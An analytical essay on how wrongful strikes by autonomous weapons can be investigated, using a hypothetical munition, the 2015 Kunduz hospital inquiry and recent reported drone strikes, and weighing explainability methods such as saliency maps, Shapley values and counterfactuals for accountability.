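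The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft, in which the paragraph was now number 46. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said the paragraph now held only "the essence that is needed" and did not dictate or interfere in internal matters. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed all references to traceability. When the chair summarised the adopted report for the preparatory committee, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but not records or logs, according to another United Nations transcript. The adopted report therefore appears not to include the proposal.

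This is odd, because governments that develop these weapons have praised their record-keeping. Bo and colleagues quote a 2018 British statement that there should be "an auditable trail of the decision makers" and of their assessments of whether a system suits a particular theatre. The United States argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could make it easier to investigate and report possible violations. If so, a duty to keep logs would have been a small burden on these governments. They may have been more worried about who could later demand to see the logs.

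Bo and colleagues set a stricter standard than the Utrecht sentence. They conclude that a weapon that prevented a state from tracing conduct would probably be incompatible with IHL, and that states should not deploy it. This reasoning does not rule out a rifle, which keeps no log, because the soldier who fires it can say what they saw and why they fired. For the munition, only the stored data can replace that testimony.

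### From a report to a finding

States have to investigate suspected war crimes and suppress lesser violations, but existing law leaves the method to them. Bo and colleagues found no universal guidelines. They did find wide agreement that an inquiry should be independent, impartial, prompt and effective, and should use all feasible means to establish the facts. In the valley, an inquiry might run like this:

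1. **Assess the report.** An official decides whether the hospital's information gives reasonable ground to investigate. The US military, for example, sorts reports of civilian casualties into credible and non-credible ones.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The commander on the scene secures the site if fighting allows, and the control station stops overwriting its files.
3. **Establish the deaths and their cause.** Investigators identify the dead and compare fragments and injuries with the munition and with the shell that another force fired in the same hour.
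4. **Reconstruct the engagement.** They align the clocks, put the entries in order and rerun the software on the stored images.
5. **Find out what people knew.** They interview the commander, the operator, the testers and whoever drew up the target profile, and collect the documents each of them had read.
6. **Send the findings on.** A prosecutor, a disciplinary authority, the engineers and the families need different parts of them.

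An inquiry can easily fail at the first step, when the official looks up the strike and finds a damage report recording that the munition destroyed a radar. Critics have accused internal inquiries of favouring military sources over civilian ones, and an official who did so here would close the case within minutes. Someone who wrote neither the damage report nor the hospital's report should therefore review both, together with the original pictures.

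Investigators establish the facts before choosing a legal route. According to Bo and colleagues, they start from the harmful incident and only later identify anyone responsible. A criminal investigation may follow to examine whether a war crime was committed. An administrative investigation is broader and can also cover conduct that is not criminal, such as a bad training course or a missing check. A safety investigation examines technical performance after a mishap. In the United States, it can lead to a separate accident investigation, in which investigators interview witnesses and carry out more tests.

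According to Bo and colleagues, autonomy makes the administrative and safety inquiries more important because a death is more likely to result from several small failures across an organisation than from one person's criminal plan. These inquiries also get the least attention in the debate on autonomous weapons. An army that investigates only when somebody alleges a war crime would probably never examine why the testers left farm machinery out of their tests.

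An autonomous weapon's logs can supply more detail than a soldier's memory, but if the system uses machine learning, investigators may see its inputs and outputs without understanding the steps between. Some experts think that complicated code makes it harder to connect harm to anyone's intention. Others reply that the connection is easier to make because users have to write down in advance what they want the weapon to attack. In the valley case, the second view seems right about the search area and the threshold, which are recorded in a file with a time and a name. It does not help with the water tank, because nobody had any intention about it.

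Investigators also have to distinguish an accident from a breach. Bo and colleagues note that critics already fault past inquiries for too often calling deaths regrettable accidents, and technical complexity makes that conclusion more tempting. If a classifier malfunctioned, investigators ought to ask whether testers could have found the fault and whether anyone had.

### One death, four explanations

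Suppose that investigators have ruled out the shell and recovered the following timeline, with every time corrected to the control station's clock.

| Time | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Day before, 16:10 | Commander signs the order and the map of the search area | Headquarters |
| 13:30:00 | Operator loads the profile, with a threshold of 0.85 | Settings file |
| 14:00:00 | Launch | Control station |
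| 14:09:40 | Munition scores an object by the farm at 0.70 and flies on | Transmitted log |
| 14:22:05.0 | Truck with a water tank scores 0.91 | Transmitted log |
| 14:22:05.3 | Screen shows "match 0.91" | Screen recording |
| 14:22:13.3 | Last moment for an abort; no command sent | Both logs |
| 14:22:15 | Transmission ends | Control station |
| 14:50 | "One radar vehicle destroyed" | Damage report |

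At least four explanations fit the timeline. To choose between them, investigators compare the timeline with what the army had approved, then change one thing at a time and see whether the attack would still have happened.

| Fault in | What the comparison shows | Test | Whose decisions to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings | Testers had approved a threshold of 0.95 | At 0.95, a score of 0.91 triggers no attack | The operator, and whoever should have checked the file |
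| The recogniser | The settings were correct, but an update had changed the software | The approved version scores the same image 0.62 | The engineers, and the reviewers who released the update without a retest |
| The display | The munition sent "farm building 60 metres: not permitted", and the screen left it out | With the warning, 18 of 20 other crews abort in time | The interface designers and those who accepted the screen |
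| The order | Software, settings and screen all matched the approval, which excluded farm buildings | With the farm outside the search area, the munition never reaches the truck | The commander, and the staff who drew the map and gave the briefing |

The two workers die at the same moment in all four versions, and the log shows the same missing abort command. An inquiry that stopped at the log would blame the operator each time, although the operator made the decisive mistake in at most one version. Even in that version, 0.85 may have been the default printed on the form.

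Changing one thing at a time can mislead investigators when there are two faults. Say the operator loaded a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.95, and the updated software scored the truck 0.97. Correcting only the threshold would not have prevented the attack, because 0.97 exceeds 0.95. The wrong threshold then looks harmless, but it could allow an attack on another object that scores 0.91, which the correct threshold would exclude. Investigators should therefore report every departure from what the army had approved, including those that made no difference on the day. Any one of several corrections may also have been enough to save the workers, in which case there is no single cause to name.

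### Kunduz, 2015

The US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how much of this an inquiry can recover when people carried out the attack and are alive to answer questions. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, presented the first findings that November, and US Central Command released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages in April 2016.

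The inquiry reconstructed the events in detail. The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early in response to an emergency, without the usual briefing or the list of places it must not strike. Its electronic systems then failed in flight, so it could not send video or exchange electronic messages. The crew believed a missile threatened the aircraft and moved away from its planned orbit. From there, the coordinates of the intended target, a building Afghan forces wanted to clear, directed the crew's sensors to an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the description it had received over the radio, and found the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

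About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram. Headquarters had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match. Firing began at 02:08. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by telephone at 02:20, but those in command did not understand the mistake until 02:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing.

In terms of the valley example, nearly everything went wrong at once. The information the crew should have loaded was missing, the data link was not working, people at headquarters did not connect two numbers they had, and the crew matched a building to a description much as the munition matched an outline to a profile. Investigators learned the reason for that last error because they could ask the crew why it had trusted the description over the coordinates, which they could not do with a munition.

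There were several kinds of gaps. Headquarters had no video feed, so it had no pictures of its own from the attack. The list of protected sites had never reached the aircraft. MSF protested that an armoured vehicle had forced its way into the compound twelve days after the attack and destroyed potential evidence. Redactions hid parts of the published report. MSF asked for an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body provided for in Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Afghanistan did not give the required consent.

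Sixteen members of the US forces, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. None faced criminal charges. The inquiry found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. MSF considered the punishments inadequate. The inquiry explained the attack fairly well, since its findings covered the ground commander and headquarters as well as the crew that fired. However, the US military was investigating itself, and outsiders cannot check what the redactions cover.

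### Strikes reported in 2025 and 2026

There is far less public evidence about autonomous weapons. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that it had flown without any link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there.

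These findings show that investigators can learn a good deal from wreckage, including the fact that matters most for classifying the weapon. They also suggest that the software may not have chosen these victims. The drone apparently hit something on the way to its target, so the recogniser may have worked and the fault may have been in the navigation or the planned route. Even if the drone had reached the tanks, people would still have to explain why they attacked a petrol station with civilians nearby. The answers are in the order, the settings and the test results, which Russia holds, and there is no sign that it has published them.

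About two years earlier, a swarm of ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The attack is known mainly through the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that AI had identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says these were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. Kokhanovskyy's account is useful evidence that the system was autonomous, but it can't replace an investigation. "At least two" suggests that even the number of dead is uncertain. If a maker expects a system to kill everything in an area, the system needs very good records of how someone established that only soldiers were there.

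Strikes in which software suggests a target and people decide to attack leave different evidence. In February 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation of Israel's use of American AI models. One case was a November 2023 airstrike on a car in southern Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably helped to pinpoint a house, and that people would then have decided on the strike. The error could have come from old information about the house or from a mistake about the car. The Israeli military denied using AI in the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

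That answer leaves open whether AI helped select the target. If a program put the house on a list three weeks earlier, the family might be alive without that program, even though no AI took part in the strike. An inquiry would need the program's recommendation, the information behind it and a record of what the analyst checked before accepting it. Unlike in Zaporizhzhia, a person can explain why they chose this car, but outsiders did not learn what that person saw or how long they looked.

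### Returning the findings to the people who need them

Once engineers have traced the strike in the valley to the water tank, operators need to know within days that raised water tanks can look like radars. The designers need the original images, because a description such as "confuses water tanks with antennas" is too vague to retrain a recogniser. The lawyers and testers who approved the munition need the new error rate to decide whether their approval still holds.

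Correcting a weapon creates further work, because the US directive on autonomous weapons requires renewed testing after any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tests check that the system has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. The rule is sensible, but it means that the quickest response to a death is usually to restrict the weapon's use while engineers work on the software.

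The findings often never get that far, partly because damage reports are wrong. If five brigades each launched 100 munitions over farmland, at the 15 per cent error rate that testers found there, 75 attacks would hit the wrong target. If analysts recorded 60 of those as destroyed radars, each brigade would know of only three errors in its 100 launches, on average. That is close to the 2 per cent given in the manual for desert, so nobody would worry. A central office that checked a random sample of 50 of the 500 damage reports against the original pictures could expect to find seven or eight wrong attacks, and would know something was wrong.

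Critics cited by Bo and colleagues complain that investigators treat each incident separately and so miss systemic problems and fail to learn from earlier cases. Bo and colleagues suggest that states study and categorise how autonomous weapons fail. If every inquiry recorded its findings under the same headings, such as settings, recogniser, display and order, somebody could notice, for example, that four deaths in different brigades all began with the same default threshold.

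Fear of punishment also leads people to withhold information. An operator who expects a reprimand has little reason to report that the munition nearly hit a tractor, yet near misses can warn an army of a problem before anyone is harmed. Armed forces can keep what people tell safety investigators out of disciplinary hearings, as the US Air Force does. But courts and families cannot use those statements either, so a separate accountability inquiry has to gather its own evidence.

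Finally, a finding may reach the right office and change nothing because no one there has to act on it, as happened with the early test reports on Patriot. The munition's statement of limits can prevent this because it expires after any wrong attack that nobody can explain. If the army enforces the expiry, launches over farmland stop by default until the engineers, testers and lawyers justify resuming them.

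## Explaining the software's decision, and whether that is needed

Rerunning the stored image from the valley reproduces the score of 0.91 but does not explain it, because in a large neural network the score results from millions of multiplications and there is no line of code about antennas. Engineers may suspect that the water tank caused the score, but each of the several ways they have to check this can mislead them.

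### Which parts of the picture mattered

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay that is brightest over the parts that supposedly mattered most. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, measures how strongly the network's output score responds to small changes in the patterns it has detected, and highlights where the most influential patterns occur.

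Other methods remove parts of the picture and see what happens to the score. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose the recogniser gives 0.10 to a blank image, 0.50 to the truck with its tank, 0.40 to the farmyard without the truck, and 0.91 to the whole picture:

truck = [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.91 − 0.40)] / 2 = 0.455

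farmyard = [(0.40 − 0.10) + (0.91 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.355

The two values add up to 0.81, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.91, and the farmyard accounts for 44 per cent of it. Perhaps most of the radars in the training pictures were parked beside buildings. If so, retraining the recogniser to ignore water tanks would leave much of the problem in place.

Real target recognisers have this fault. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) used Shapley values to study networks that recognise targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are built up from radar echoes. Such networks can identify target types better than chance from patches of background that contain no target, because they have learned background differences that happen to go with each type. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023)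 found that recognition became less accurate as the background in the image increased. An investigator who discovered this fault in the munition would want to question whoever collected the training images.

A saliency map shows where in an image a network found evidence for an answer, but not how it used that evidence. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map of the evidence that an animal is a Siberian husky looks remarkably similar to a heat map of the evidence that it is a flute. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps of this kind, which concern a single answer, from contrastive maps, which show what favoured one answer over another. In the valley, knowing why the network chose "radar vehicle" over "farm truck" would be more useful than knowing where it found signs of a radar.

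### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. If x is the image and f(x) its score, the software searches for the image x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is below 0.85. Suppose the score falls to 0.55 when engineers paint out the tank, and to 0.50 when they paint out the farmyard. Either change alone would have prevented the attack. This resembles how lawyers think about causes, and it leads directly to a practical instruction, such as keeping the munition away from raised tanks.

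Both counterfactuals are true, but an army that reported only the one about the tank would make the strike look like bad luck, while the one about the farmyard points to a mistake in the training data. The search for counterfactuals can also produce a change that no camera would record, such as a faint pattern of altered pixels that people cannot see. Engineers can guard against this by photographing a similar truck in a similar yard, with and without the tank.

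### Similar examples

Example-based explanation retrieves the training pictures that the network represents most similarly to the new one. If the five closest matches all show radars beside barns, or if one shows a water truck mislabelled as a radar, the investigator learns something about the training data that a heat map would not show.

The search can mislead because it always returns something. If the training set has no photographs of water tanks, the five nearest pictures will still be radars, and a reader may conclude that the truck looked like one. Similarity also doesn't establish that those pictures caused the mistake. To test that, engineers can retrain the recogniser without them and see whether the truck's score drops.

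### Models that people can read

Engineers can avoid some of this investigation by building a model whose steps people can follow. A simple recogniser might give four points for a raised antenna, two for a heavy chassis and four for a radar signal, and attack when the total reaches six. Investigators could then see from the log that the truck got four points for an "antenna" and two for its chassis, and that somebody had chosen a rule that allowed an attack on a vehicle emitting no radar signal.

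The explanation is exact, but only at that level. If a neural network decides whether there is a raised antenna, the reason for its "yes" is still hidden. A readable rule also does not guarantee good behaviour. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood gives the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source ahead of them. Anyone can understand this rule, but it generally does not distinguish between a military transmitter and a civilian one.

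### Plausible but wrong

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what influenced the output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. A heat map that highlights the water tank is plausible, so an investigator who already suspects the tank may look no further, even if painting the tank out of the image would hardly change the score.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published two "sanity checks" for saliency maps. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the network has learned. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could not learn what the objects really were. A map that reflects what a network has learned should look quite different in these tests, but some methods produced much the same picture. Such a map mostly traces the edges in the image, so it would have outlined the water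 tank whatever the recogniser had learned.

Later researchers have tried to measure faithfulness, but the measurements can mislead too. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. In their deletion test, they removed patches of the scan in the order a map ranked them and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. The figures below are average areas under the confidence curve for three of the methods and for a random order. A lower figure means a more faithful map.

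| How they removed a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Filled it with the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Left it out of the computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When the missing patches were replaced with black squares, the maps did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. This is probably because black squares are unlike anything in a normal scan, so the network's confidence drops sharply wherever they are placed. When the network ignored the missing patches instead, the same maps clearly beat a random order. Looking at the maps could not replace the test, because most of them highlighted the lesion in malignant cases but their scores differed considerably.

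Poolpol and colleagues studied one medical task, with a network that classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, so their ranking of methods may not hold for target recognisers. But the problem they found would matter in any inquiry, because the army's expert and the families' expert could each choose the deletion test that suited their side. An inquiry should therefore decide which test to use before anyone sees the results.

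With radar images, people can easily confuse the two qualities. *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (2025) compared six methods and found that Grad-CAM's highlights spread too widely and sometimes fell on the background. It attributes this to how radar forms images, and reports that its own method locates the target accurately. That may be right, but such networks sometimes do rely on the background. A map that highlights the background could then be the faithful one, and a tidy map of the vehicle could hide the fault.

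### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study which of a network's units respond to what, and how those responses combine into an output. In the munition's recogniser, they might find a unit that responds to thin upright structures, switch it off, and see the truck's score fall from 0.91 to 0.60. This is better evidence than a heat map because it tests whether the unit affects the score. The test can still mislead if the unit also responds to something unrelated, or if other units do the same job when that unit is off.

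Much of the best-known work of this kind concerns language models, which process text, and its leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including forensic investigation of what a model was "thinking" when it did something unwanted.

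Translating internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal numbers in words and a third to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and did not directly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions still became more informative. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, though they do not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

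The interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic and argues that a language model's individual neurons are easier to understand than people had assumed. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire found that most neurons have a single role, and that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

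None of these results is about target recognisers. A recogniser that fits on a small drone has far fewer parts than a large language model and one narrow task, so engineers may find it easier to analyse. But its worst mistakes involve objects that nobody anticipated, and researchers would have to anticipate them to look for the relevant units. Until somebody has analysed the particular recogniser, an army cannot promise a court a full account of how it works.

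### Wood's case for reliability and familiarity

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that explanations help the people who design weapons and find their faults, but argues that they do little for the people who use them in battle. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and it is clear why, for example, a ship's gun that reacts to speed and heading fires. Even when a system is opaque, Wood argues, soldiers mainly need to predict when it will work. If they know that a munition often goes wrong over farmland, they can keep it away from farms without knowing why.

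Explanations also tend to come at the wrong time. No one reads an unsupervised weapon's explanations during the flight. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or too short to be representative. If someone supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit what the software gets wrong, while a complete one takes too long to read.

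Wood's larger worry is that armies with explainable weapons might decide that anyone with general training could operate any of them, or might treat explainability as a box to tick. Wood would rather give each system a dedicated handler who trains with it, as armies do with combat dogs. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy, some of which mean that Buddy should be put on the leash. Wood would therefore predict Buddy's behavior better than an animal psychologist who may know more about why dogs sniff.

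The point about timing is hard to rebut, and the example of the operator with eight seconds illustrates it well. The comparison with dogs is weaker, because a handler lives with the same dog for years and sees its mistakes, whereas a loitering munition attacks once and its operator may never learn that it hit the wrong vehicle. A software update can also change the behaviour of every munition overnight.

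It is also unclear how well people can predict a system's behaviour without some idea of why it behaves that way. If engineers know that the munition reacts to raised outlines, they can warn commanders about floodlight masts and grain elevators, even if neither appeared in test flights. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the surroundings and the user. This seems true, and it makes explanations more valuable, because somebody has to work out which features of the surroundings matter.

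Explaining the software's decision matters less when the task is narrow. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) maintains that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable in a narrow range of lawful behaviours. In open water with no civilian traffic, a commander may learn nearly as much from a good test record as from an explanation.

### The case for requiring explanations

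When the US defence research agency DARPA was funding early work on explainable AI, some hoped it would help settle the legal debate over autonomous weapons. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that testers could learn which cues a weapon relied on, and that responsibility would then fall on whoever had decided to delegate a task to it. A weapon might even attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. The research on faithfulness makes that last idea look risky, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation would let the attack proceed.

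In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) make the fullest legal case for explaining the software's decisions. Before adopting a weapon, a state has to know that it can distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Testers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so they need to see how it reaches its decisions to check that it has learned the right thing. After an unlawful strike, the state must prevent a repeat, either by finding the cause and correcting every system that shares it or by withdrawing the weapon.

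Their third argument is about blame. In *US v. Coscia*, an American court held in 2017 that a trader had intended to manipulate a market with an algorithm, largely because of testimony that he had asked for a program that did so. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and the system had discovered the manipulation by itself, that evidence of intent would have been missing. People can therefore avoid blame when they use an opaque system, because they don't know what it will do. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate IHL.

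The word "fully" matters in that conclusion, because engineers can still learn something about the munition's opaque recogniser by rerunning it with the tank painted out of the image and comparing the scores. Kwik and Van Engers themselves note that opacity comes in degrees. Their point about blame also has limits, because a commander who knows the error rate is aware of the risk. Explanations matter more when the error was new, because they help investigators decide whether competent testers should have found it.

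The law professor Scott Sullivan argues more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders cannot properly apply distinction, proportionality or precautions without understanding the basis for a system's outputs. For example, it is difficult to verify a target without knowing why the software selected it. This is persuasive for programs that recommend targets to people. Sullivan cites the Gospel, an Israeli system that officials credited with raising the number of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Somebody still has to judge each of those targets, and needs a basis for doing so. Nobody assesses the output of the munition in the valley before it strikes, so the commander's legal judgement has to concern the launch. Sullivan also fears that commanders will be unable to see how software weighed civilian harm against military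 advantage, but the munition did no such weighing.

Requiring explanations may also lead to more civilian deaths if the more readable model makes more mistakes. Suppose an opaque recogniser causes 20 wrong attacks in every 1,000 launches and a readable one causes 30. If engineers can trace and remove half of the readable model's errors after the first 1,000 launches, it will cause 15 per 1,000 from then on. After 3,000 launches each model will have caused 60 wrong attacks, and beyond that the readable one will have the lower total. But engineers might also improve the opaque model by retraining it on its mistakes without understanding them, in which case the readable one may never catch up. Kwik and Van Engers returned to this trade-off in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023). The question is partly empirical, and an army can answer that part only by building and testing both models.

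### The reasons soldiers give

If an infantryman had fired at the truck, a court could ask why. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that understanding why a person acted is essential to judging how culpable they are, and that people need to trace an AI system's reasoning for the same purpose. The parallel is only partial, because software has no guilt of its own to judge. Its reasons matter as evidence of what its designers, testers and users could have known.

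Soldiers' reasons are also less dependable than the comparison suggests. Several of the Vincennes' crew sincerely remembered an aircraft descending while the ship's system recorded it climbing. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Wood likewise observes that people are opaque, even to themselves. A soldier's account, like a heat map, can therefore be plausible without describing what produced the decision.

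Courts judge soldiers without a full account of what happened in their brains. They compare a soldier's testimony with what the soldier could see, what other witnesses say and what a reasonable person would have believed. It would therefore be odd to demand a complete description of a neural network's mechanism.

Still, there are reasons to be stricter with the software in some ways. Commanders have a fair idea of the mistakes people make, such as misjudging a shape at dusk, but a network may mistake a water tank for a radar in perfect light. A soldier can also answer follow-up questions. For the software, investigators have to use experiments instead, which they can run a thousand times with one detail changed. If engineers say that the water tank caused the attack, the inquiry can give them 20 new pictures of trucks, with and without water tanks, and ask them to predict the recogniser's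 scores before running it. An explanation that fails this test should count for little, however sensible it sounds.

### Before, during and after

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines explainability in relation to a particular group of people, a context and the thing that needs explaining. Much of the dispute over explainability in weapons comes from leaving these three unstated.

| | Reviewer beforehand | Operator during the flight | Investigator afterwards |
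|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Months | Seconds | Weeks or months |
| Question | What does the recogniser react to, and where will that go wrong? | Is there a reason to abort? | Why this truck, and could anyone have known? |
| Useful explanation | Attribution and counterfactuals across thousands of test images | One fact that the operator can check, such as a farm building 60 metres away | Reruns of the stored image with one thing changed |
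| Main danger | A plausible pattern ends the search for others | The operator takes the explanation for a justification | Each side's expert chooses a convenient method |

The two sides hardly disagree about the operator. Kwik and Van Engers concede that nobody can realistically analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake, and that demanding it then would probably be neither reasonable nor efficient. They want engineers to find an algorithm's weaknesses earlier and pass them on as plain instructions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) similarly warns that too much detail could delay operators' decisions at a critical moment. But in the operator experiments described earlier, reasons sometimes helped people reject bad advice, which suggests that Wood is too pessimistic about cases where there is time to read them.

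Wood also agrees that explanations are valuable in development and after something goes wrong. It is still disputed whether a state may use a weapon that has an excellent test record but makes decisions nobody can explain. For Wood, it may be enough that users can predict what the weapon will do. Kwik and Van Engers would probably object if the system were completely opaque. The answer probably depends on how close civilians are, as does the amount of testing a weapon needs.

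Wood's argument is also incomplete for cases where someone has been killed. The troubleshooter Wood describes is an engineer who wants to repair the weapon and can keep the explanation inside the army. A court or a foreign ministry needs an explanation that someone outside the army can test, which requires access to the stored image, the software version and the recogniser itself. An army can leave explanations off the operator's screen, as Wood would prefer, but it must arrange that access before the first launch.
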